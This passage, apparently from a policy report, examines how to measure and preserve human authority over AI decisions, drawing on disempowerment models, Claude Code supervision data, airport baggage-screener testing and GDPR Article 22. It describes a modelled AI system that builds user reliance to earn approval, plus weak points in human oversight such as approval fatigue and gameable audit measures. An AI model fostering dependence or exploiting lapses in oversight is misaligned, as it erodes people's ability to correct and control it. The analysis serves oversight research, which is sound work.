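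Collusion is harder to repair. If both managers agree to stop at 100, each saves 6 per period. The agreement is fragile because a manager who secretly breaks it gains 14 while the other loses 20, but people who deal with each other for years can punish cheating later. Carmakers have done something similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed, between 2009 and 2014, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement to the Commission.

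## What would a benchmark for human decision authority measure?

Both of Meadows' remedies depend on measurement. Japanese officials can test how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but there is no agreed measure of how much authority people hold over decisions that AI makes or prepares. Researchers have proposed indicators for whole societies and an index for one person who takes advice from an AI system. Agencies and companies fall between these two scales, and airport security offers a more practical method for them.

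### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics.

| Area | Some of the proposed indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Economy | Human labour's and AI's shares of GDP; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
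| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security services; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

They would also track how changes in one area affect another, for example through AI's part in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

At least one of these indicators has a long history. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a large fall should be easy to see. But the labour share measures income, and people could keep an income while losing their say. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people live well on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. The complexity of legislation is an even weaker indicator, because legislatures wrote incomprehensible laws long before AI, and an AI system could write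 short, clear laws that no legislator had thought about.

The proposal leaves open how to tell AI that helps people get what they want from AI that displaces their influence. Nor does it combine the indicators into one measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the problem of control as a single gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to constrain them:

G = C_AI − C_control

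Neither quantity has an agreed scale, though, so the formula is only shorthand. Nobody could hold a government to a value of G.

A benchmark could also measure one institution at a time. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity as a whole has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed means of controlling itself. A tax office, by contrast, has someone in charge, a stated task and a list of decisions. Measuring institutions separately would miss the effects they have on one another, but someone could be held accountable for each result.

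### What a person could have achieved alone

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines a loss of power for one person advised by an AI system. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver has the same goals but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

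In the model, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can change ε:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and δ is 0, a person who starts out fully independent follows the advice 14% of the time after 15 messages and 63% after 100.

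The index of disempowerment at time t is

Dis(t) = V_alone(start) − E[V(t)]

The first term is what the person could have achieved from their starting position without any AI, judged by the goals they had then. V(t) is what they can achieve from their position at time t, given how much they now rely on the advice and how good it actually is. E is the average over the ways events could have gone. The first term never changes, so it is a fixed standard that people can't lower by getting used to the assistant.

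Oberman splits the index into three parts:

Dis = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

As an invented example, suppose a person could have achieved 100 alone at the start. Past advice has led them into a worse position, from which they could achieve only 90 alone, so the displacement is 100 − 90 = 10. They now follow the advice so often that if it turned hostile they could be sure of only 60, so the channel loss is 90 − 60 = 30. The advice is in fact good and they can expect 85, so the adviser's credit is 85 − 60 = 25. The index is 10 + 30 − 25 = 15, which equals 100 − 85.

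If the advice improved until the person could expect 100, the index would be zero, even though they could be sure of only 60 without the adviser's goodwill. The full index therefore measures how well off people are, and an official who approved everything a good system proposed might score very well. The channel loss comes closer to measuring human decision authority, because it depends on what people could be sure of if the system stopped serving them.

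The index assumes that people's unaided skill stays the same, so it still scores a driver who can no longer find the way as if they could. Oberman acknowledges this and notes that fading skills would add a further loss. A practical benchmark would therefore have to test unaided work directly. The paper is also purely theoretical. To apply the index, someone would have to estimate ε from behaviour, and a public agency has no single set of goals by which to value the outcomes.

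Oberman's most practical result is about when to test. An AI system rewarded for users' approval can gain by making people more reliant, even if this lowers approval at first, as long as the relationship lasts long enough to make up the loss. In Oberman's numerical example, the system's best strategy includes building reliance when sessions last 16 rounds, but not when they last 15. A safety check at launch would find nothing wrong in either case. An institution should therefore repeat its tests for as long as it uses the system. It also shouldn't treat user satisfaction as evidence of control, because in this model satisfaction rises with reliance. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) also suggest tracking disempowerment over time to detect it early.

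### How often people intervene now

The most detailed data on human intervention come from programming. Anthropic can see how closely people supervise Claude Code, its AI agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A benchmark would therefore show experienced users giving up authority if it counted approvals, but gaining it if it counted interruptions. Anthropic explains this as a change from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in.

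Fewer interventions can also mean that people have less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The company also examined nearly a million actions, such as running a command or sending an email, by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic made these judgments using Claude, which had no access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

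None of this shows whether the people who approved an action understood it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they do disagree with it when they have something substantial to consider. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

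To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

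The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to justify a product change. Still, with a measured rate of 13.6%, the bias would have to be very large for supervision to be effective.

The product change itself complicates a benchmark that counts approvals. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. That will have reduced the share of actions people approve, but it didn't make anyone less able to supervise the agent. If most of the earlier approvals were reflexive, people lost much less authority than a count of approvals would suggest.

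### Five things an institution could measure

An agency or company could measure at least five things, and managers under pressure could make each look better than it is.

| Measure | How to test it | How to game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of decisions a person signs | Count signatures | Sign without reading |
| Share of AI proposals people override | Compare proposals with final decisions | Make trivial changes |
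| Time needed to stop the system | Order a stop without warning | Warn the staff, or stop a copy that is doing nothing |
| Ability to work without the system | Switch it off and check the work | Pick a quiet week, postpone hard cases or bring back retired staff |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Insert errors with known answers | Plant easy errors, tip off reviewers or let them reject everything |

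Signatures measure nominal authority. They are worth counting, since an official who never sees a decision can't change it, but a perfect score is very weak evidence of effective authority.

Override rates are hard to interpret because the right rate depends on how good the system is. If 5% of its proposals are wrong, ideal reviewers override 5%. If the system improves until only 1% are wrong, the same reviewers override 1% without having lost any authority. A rule that required them to keep overriding 5% would force them to override correct proposals in 4% of all decisions. Following advice is not always a loss of authority either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, treats disempowerment as distinct from deference. One of its concerns is that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work at odds with human values. Such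 a team might have a high override rate and still drift from those values if people corrected only details.

A stopping standard measured in minutes becomes weaker as a system gets faster. Suppose an agency requires that staff be able to halt a system within ten minutes. A system that makes 60 decisions an hour can make up to ten more before it stops. If a later version makes 6,000 an hour, it can make up to 1,000, although the agency still meets its standard. A limit on the number of decisions made before the system stops, or on the harm they could do, would be more stable.

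The power to stop a system also depends on being able to work without it. An agency that can switch off its software in a minute but can't pay benefits by hand will hesitate to use the switch. People who use AI for much of the week may lose skills because they have less time to practice unaided. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user. A shutdown exercise should last long enough to reveal a growing backlog, and someone should check the quality of the work as well as the quantity.

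Of the five, planted errors come closest to measuring effective authority in everyday review, because the tester knows the right answer and can see whether the reviewer changed the outcome. Airports have long used this method.

### How airports test baggage screeners

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and hardly ever see a bomb. This makes their performance hard to assess and also makes it worse, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Threat image projection addresses both problems. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the screener spots it. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image;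 otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit office, describes a similar American rule, with a monthly target that the government keeps secret. American testers also try to smuggle dangerous items through checkpoints. Screeners who miss one must immediately stop doing the task they were doing until they have retrained.

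Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners' scores on planted images predict how well they catch real prohibited items. They analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 tests in which someone tried to smuggle a real prohibited item. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the smuggled items, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a test for a score one standard deviation higher.

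The planted images were easier to detect than real threats, however: screeners found 79% of the smuggled items and a larger share of the planted ones. An earlier study, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), suggests this is partly because some planted images look artificial. An agency could use scores on planted errors to compare reviewers or follow a trend, but it shouldn't assume that someone who catches 90% of planted errors catches 90% of real ones.

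Scores for individuals also need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the images weren't too easy. For a score that affects someone's job, they recommend higher reliability, which required 214 images on average. The average screener saw 345 in half a year, or fewer than 60 a month. A monthly score would therefore be too imprecise to justify penalising anyone, though a whole checkpoint's monthly score could still be useful.

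Average scores at the airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had only about 1,000 in each of its two libraries and replaced at least 10% a year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. The same doubt would apply to any office that reused its planted errors.

Testing can also improve the performance it measures, but narrowly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, when only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a further experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended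 on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Officials who practise on planted arithmetic mistakes may therefore get better at spotting such mistakes without getting better at noticing that a system treats one group of applicants unfairly.

Managers can influence the scores too. Rapiscan Systems, which makes baggage scanners, advertises that a supervisor can change how often planted images appear, what kinds of threat they show and which library they come from. This is useful for training, but it would let a manager who is judged on the scores choose easy images. Since 2024 the British aviation regulator, the CAA, has required outside approval of the image libraries for one class of cabin-baggage scanner. An operator has to change 10% of the images to renew the approval.

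Automation can also keep planted tests from reaching the people they are meant to test. Some airports can use software that clears simple bags without showing them to a screener. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids this software from clearing an image that contains a planted threat, so the screener still sees the test. An office where one AI system checks another's work would need the same exception. Otherwise the second system would catch most of the planted errors, and the officials would get good results without looking at the work themselves.

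### An invented example: a benefits office

Suppose an AI system prepares 10,000 benefits decisions a quarter and officials sign every one, so their nominal authority is 100%. The agency plants errors, such as a wrong income or a child left out, and makes sure none reaches an applicant. Over four quarters, the officials correct 72%, 60%, 45% and 30% of the planted errors. Three possible standards give different results.

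| Quarter | Decisions signed | Planted errors corrected | No more than 15 points below last quarter | Fixed floor of 60% | Best performance so far (72%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 72% | No earlier quarter | Met | Sets the standard |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | Met | Met | Broken |
| 3 | 100% | 45% | Met | Broken | Broken |
| 4 | 100% | 30% | Met | Broken | Broken |

The rule based on the last quarter is a moving standard. The agency never breaks it despite losing 42 points in nine months, and it could fall to 15% in the next quarter and still comply. The fixed floor triggers a warning in the third quarter. The best-performance standard triggers one in the second, when officials still catch most of the errors and the agency has less to repair.

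The decline means more applicants receive wrong decisions. If 5% of the system's proposals are wrong and officials catch real errors as often as planted ones, 140 wrong decisions go out in the first quarter and 350 in the fourth. The decline also shifts control from officials to the system. The share of planted errors that officials correct is a rough estimate of E in Aghion and Tirole's model, the probability that the superior is informed. If the system always has a proposal ready, its share of effective control rises from 28% to 70%, even though officials still sign every decision.

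How reliable these results are depends on how many errors the agency plants. The drop from 72% to 60% could plausibly be chance with 100 planted errors a quarter, but almost certainly isn't with 400. Those numbers are 1% and 4% of the office's decisions, the range airports use. Chance also makes a strict best-performance standard unfair, because an office whose true rate stayed at 72% would score below 72% about half the time. A margin of four points would solve most of this, because with 400 planted errors such an office would score below 68% only about one time in 25. But the margin must always count from the record, because one that counts from the last quarter turns into the moving standard in the table.

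An official who rejected every proposal would catch 100% of the planted errors, so the agency should also record how often officials change decisions that were right. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate the equivalent false alarms at airports, because screeners also reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

The agency should then follow each correction through to the final decision. If a supervisor or the software routinely restores the original proposal, the officials can detect errors but can't change the outcome. Even a good result would cover only decisions with a known right answer. Many government choices have none, such as whether to investigate fraud more aggressively or pay people faster. For those choices, a better test would be to change the policy and see whether the decisions change as intended.

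### Whose best performance?

The best-performance standard in the example is based on the office's own record. An agency could also take its standard from another institution, or from a drill in which staff know they are being tested and have time to do well.

An office's best past year is the easiest of these standards to defend, since nobody can call it impossible or claim that the cases were different. But an office that was always careless gets a low standard, and one that began testing two years after it adopted AI may record an already eroded level as its best. Pauly's shifting baseline describes the same problem across generations of fishers.

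Comparing an institution with the best similar one avoids both problems and, like Shleifer's yardstick competition, weakens the incentive to hold back. But the institutions have to be similar enough. Screeners at one airport caught 79% of smuggled items and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but these rates don't show which group is better at supervision, because the two had different training, tasks and reasons to care. Benefits offices in neighbouring regions could be compared if a third party gave them all the same planted errors. The standard should be the best result any of them has ever achieved, so that it doesn't fall if they all adopt the same AI system and decline together.

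A drill shows what people can do when they are paying attention, so no office should expect to match its drill results every week. Drill results are the natural standard for stopping a system or working without it, because officials may never have to do either in ordinary work. For everyday review, comparing a drill with a surprise test helps show what kind of help officials need. If they catch 80% of errors in the drill and 40% in a surprise test during normal work, they still have the skill, and lighter workloads or fewer trivial approvals might help. If both figures have fallen to 40%, they need training or practice without AI.

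Many institutions will have no record from before AI. If some offices have not yet adopted the system, the agency should test them before they do, and delay adoption in a few randomly chosen offices for comparison. If every office already uses it, the agency could plant errors in closed cases from earlier years and ask experienced staff to review them unaided. The results would show what staff can do now, which may be less than they could do before. The agency should therefore treat the first figure as provisional and let later evidence raise it but not lower it.

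If the agency has no usable comparison, it could start from the harm it is willing to accept. In the invented office, a limit of 150 wrong decisions a quarter would require officials to catch 70% of the system's 500 errors. If the system improved to 200 errors, the same limit would require them to catch only 25%. A standard based on harm therefore lets human authority shrink as AI gets better. This is sensible if authority matters only for preventing mistakes. A government that has other reasons to keep people able to overrule the system would have to set a separate minimum for that ability.

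## Should human authority be held at a fixed level where AI decides better?

Meadows' remedies rest on the assumption that more of the measured thing is better, which is true of clean beaches but may not be true of human decisions. If an AI system judges benefits claims more accurately than officials do, reserving a fixed share of claims for officials means that some applicants will get the wrong payment, and will probably wait longer for it.

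Even a rule that only requires officials to review the system's proposals can do harm. Officials remove errors when they correct wrong proposals and add errors when they change right ones. Suppose the system is wrong in a share p of cases, and officials correct a share c of its wrong proposals and spoil a share f of its right ones. Review then reduces errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

In the invented benefits office, 500 of the system's 10,000 proposals were wrong, and officials at their best corrected 72% of those, or 360. If they also wrongly changed 2% of the 9,500 correct proposals, they would add 190 errors, so review would still be worth having. But if the system improved until only 100 proposals were wrong, the same officials, working just as carefully, would correct 72 errors and add 198.

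### When people and AI decide together

Most of the evidence supports the objection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and compared human–AI combinations with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse. They did better when people alone outperformed AI, but worse when AI alone outperformed people.

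Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

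A medical trial suggests how the loss happens. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases with ordinary reference tools, two with the AI model GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below leading models working alone, and they often left out good recommendations that the model had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the model's answers to them, so the physicians did know things that the model missed. The scoring was strict about omissions, which may have penalised physicians for writing briefly.

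Physicians also have trouble telling when to trust AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that physicians gave with and without AI. When only the AI was right, physicians switched to its answer 64.3% of the time, and when only the physician was right, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They gave up right answers at about the same rate as they kept wrong ones, so the benefit came mainly from the AI being right more often when the two disagreed.

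People can improve on a stronger system's results if they decide the right cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), AI rated factual accuracy correctly 87.7% of the time and people 75.1%. When people decided only the cases where the AI had low confidence, combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those cases, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. These figures imply that people decided about 15% of the cases. If they had decided a random half, accuracy would have dropped to about 81%. Which cases people decide therefore matters more than how many, and a standard that sets only the share of human decisions does not account for this.

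Reviewers may not find those cases on their own. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants on bail. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked.

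Child protection provides the best evidence on the other side. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in an American county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score predicting how likely the child was to end up in foster care. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better than the score alone would have.

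That last comparison is a simulation, because the law didn't allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone. The algorithm was a fairly simple statistical model based on past records, whereas the social workers knew what the caller had just reported. A newer system that could read the report might take away much of their advantage.

A small forecasting study suggests that casual checking can be worse than none. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, scored 77 people's forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" earns 25. People working alone averaged 14.7, and AI models alone averaged 5.5. Nine people who used AI mainly to check a guess they had already made averaged 31.7, worse than if they had always answered "50%". Nine others, who reasoned through the questions with the model, averaged 3.8. Both groups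 are tiny, and Ming sorted people into them afterwards, so how they used AI may not have caused the difference. AI is also getting harder for people to outperform. The best models now forecast about as well as people with exceptional records, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post by the people who run that benchmark.

### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

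Requiring human review can also lead agencies to use algorithms they should have fixed or rejected. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. These policies relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research had found that people can't do this reliably. Green argues that such rules give agencies a false sense of security and let them justify adopting a flawed system by pointing to the official who has the final say.

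The official then takes the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and said the technology hadn't failed, even though he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have been more careful, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

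Green's evidence mostly concerns tools much weaker than current AI. Better AI wouldn't necessarily make the oversight rules work, though, since reviewers may find it harder to stay alert when mistakes are rarer. Green would still restrict the use of algorithms. An agency would have to justify a system in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it relied on worked, and could use the system only after public review and approval. This would give people more say over whether to use the system at all, in place of an oversight role that they perform badly.

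### Authority over decisions, goals and withdrawal

Green's proposal points to a distinction between three kinds of authority that weakens the objection. Authority over decisions is the power to change the outcome of a particular case, such as an official's power to correct a benefits payment. Authority over goals is the power to determine what a system is for, as a legislature does when it determines who deserves support. Authority over withdrawal is the ability to take the task back, which an agency has if it could switch the software off and still pay people. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns authority over decisions.

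*Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a theory of why the level matters. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. These goals form a hierarchy, with ideals at the top, then strategic, tactical and operational goals. In a benefits system, the ideal might be that nobody goes hungry, the strategy to top up low incomes, the tactic to check what people earn, and the operational goal to pay one family the right amount this month. People can lose control of lower-level goals while keeping control of higher-level ones.

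Being in control also requires the ability to reset goals that have failed or that people no longer want. At the scale of humanity, the paper treats control as the collective ability to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. These goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. So people could let AI make most operational decisions and remain in control. But if AI that selects what people read and watch gradually changed what they wanted, they could lose control even while every AI system obeyed its instructions.

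The paper recommends that AI set lower-level goals, with people checking them, and only advise on higher-level ones. Operational choices soon prove right or wrong, and AI has many past examples to train on. Strategic choices are rare, and people may still be unable to judge them years later.

This answers much of the objection. But if control includes achieving goals reliably, officials who insist on making decisions that AI would make better are reducing the public's control, at least at the operational level.

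The levels are also hard to separate in practice. A law may grant support to people who are "unable to work" and leave officials to decide, case by case, whether that includes someone whose illness comes and goes. If AI decides all those cases, it also sets part of the goal. An agency could prevent this by sending officials the cases that raise new questions of interpretation and having the system follow their rulings. These might be a very small share of all cases, but deciding them would give officials more influence over the policy than signing thousands of routine payments.

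### Legitimacy and insurance

There may be reasons to keep people involved in individual decisions even if they make more mistakes than AI. Someone who loses a benefit may be owed an explanation from a person who can listen and has to answer for the result. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers working with an algorithm, warns that opaque systems with no person involved can leave students and advisers unable to contest a decision.

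This argument supports a right of appeal better than it supports human review of every case. If 3% of the office's 10,000 applicants appealed, officials would have 300 cases to consider properly, and each of those applicants would have chosen a human decision despite the risk of error. But some people don't know they can appeal, or are too ill or busy to do it, so an agency that relied on appeals would also have to look for mistakes in the cases of people who hadn't complained.

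Human judgement might also protect against AI errors that nobody can yet detect. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers miss 40% of errors in general. If their failures are unrelated, 2% of decisions will still be wrong after review. If the AI's mistakes are exactly the ones that reviewers tend to miss, close to 5% could still be wrong.

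The physicians in the trial by Wu and colleagues made different mistakes from the AI, which supports keeping people as insurance. But the same study found that AI models could check one another, and that teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work. A second reader therefore does not have to be a person, though people may still be the most independent option. Models built on similar data may miss the same errors, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025.

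An official who reviews the AI's proposal will miss an error that nobody can detect. It would be more useful to have officials decide a sample of cases without seeing the proposal, so that an unexpected pattern of disagreement can prompt an investigation. But officials may make more errors than the system. If they decide 500 of the 10,000 cases alone and get 10% wrong, while the system would have got 1% wrong, the sample will contain 50 wrong decisions instead of 5. The agency could avoid most of the resulting harm by comparing the two answers and resolving any difference before telling the applicant.

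### Can people set goals without practice?

All these replies assume that some people still understand the work. A health minister can set goals for surgery without knowing how to operate because the minister can ask surgeons. If AI did all the operations, the minister might eventually have only the AI to ask.

Short experiments show that people can do worse after AI help ends. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had an AI assistant for the first 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 73% for people who never had the assistant, and gave up more often. Further randomised experiments confirmed the pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was gone, although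 they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

The effect on professionals is less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly. It also cites a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies.

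In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used similar AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found more while using the AI, but afterwards they did no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial was too small to rule out a drop of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

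The doctors in both studies still examined patients themselves, so neither study comes close to full automation. The evidence can't settle what happens to people who stop doing a task for years, and none of it measures whether they become worse at choosing goals.

AI can also help people practise. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of clinics in Kenya, an AI tool commented on clinicians' decisions as they worked. The share of visits in which their first attempt triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, though this may partly be because they learned what triggered the warnings. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, suggests that people can practise without losing much accuracy. Clinicians who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's averaged 82%, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those without AI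 averaged 75%. The difference between the two groups that used AI was not statistically significant.

Legislators can probably keep authority over goals without practising deciding cases, but they need someone independent of the AI system who can tell them whether it is achieving what they asked for. Otherwise, they are like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who mostly approves what the subordinate proposes.

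Loss of skill is a more direct threat to withdrawal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a fallback. Its example is Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant reportedly did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to hiring people again. It could do so because many people still knew the job. A benefits agency might find nobody to hire if every other agency had automated the same work, so each agency's ability to withdraw depends partly on what the others do.

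### What survives the objection

The objection holds against fixing the share of decisions people make, or the rate at which they override the AI, when cases have right answers and the AI gets more of them right than people do. For those cases, it would be better to apply Meadows' remedy to the error rate and hold the agency to the lowest rate it has ever achieved, whether people or AI make the decisions. When people know something relevant that the system doesn't, as in child protection, they should keep the final say, but the agency should test whether they still have that advantage whenever the system changes.

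People should keep authority over goals, because no accuracy score can show that AI is better at choosing whom a benefits system should help. AI may well be better at predicting the consequences of each choice, and a legislature should take those predictions into account. But the legislature still has to decide which consequences it wants, and to keep the power to change its mind. Applicants should also keep the right to appeal to a person, because that right rests on what the state owes them and not only on who makes fewer mistakes.

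People should also keep the authority to withdraw an AI system where it decides better, but this costs money for staff, training and drills. How much an agency should spend depends on how much harm a failure could do before anyone repaired it. A fixed minimum is most useful here because years of good results will make the spare capacity look wasteful, even though they are weak evidence about rare failures.

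## Which legal minimums for human decisions exist, and have they held?

Several minimums for human decision authority are already law or official policy. People in the EU have a right not to have a computer alone make important decisions about them, and airliners must carry two pilots. The United States and China have affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Some of these rules protect human authority only in name, and governments have loosened or delayed others.

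### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count. Earlier laws set similar limits. A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging people's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile, and an EU directive of 1995 created a right much like the present one.

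There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A law that allows automation must include suitable safeguards. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, and the EU's Court of Justice has read it the same way.

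The word "solely" could have made Article 22 almost useless, because an organisation could have an employee click "approve" on every proposal and argue that a person had decided. Regulators and judges have closed much of this loophole. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that token involvement doesn't count, and that reviewers need the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

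So a rule that could have protected only nominal authority now protects some effective authority too. But usually nobody checks what the reviewers did until someone complains, and organisations don't have to test whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended abolishing the article, arguing that human review made it costly and impractical to automate routine decisions. Most respondents to a public consultation opposed abolition, and ministers decided to rewrite the article instead. A Conservative government began the change and a Labour government completed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

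British organisations can now fully automate most significant decisions. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, the organisation must tell people about the automation and let them comment, contest the result and have a human intervene.

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example let its AI system decide all 10,000 claims in a quarter, and 3% of applicants asked for a person. No official would see the other 9,700 decisions before they went out. Article 22 instead requires human involvement by default, although this matters less for governments than for businesses, because a national law can authorise the automation. Germany has allowed fully automated tax assessments since 2017.

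The British rules come close to the right of appeal that seemed easiest to defend where AI decides better than people. Their weakness is that they allow an organisation to automate decisions even if its AI makes more mistakes than its staff did, and people who don't object will have to live with those mistakes.

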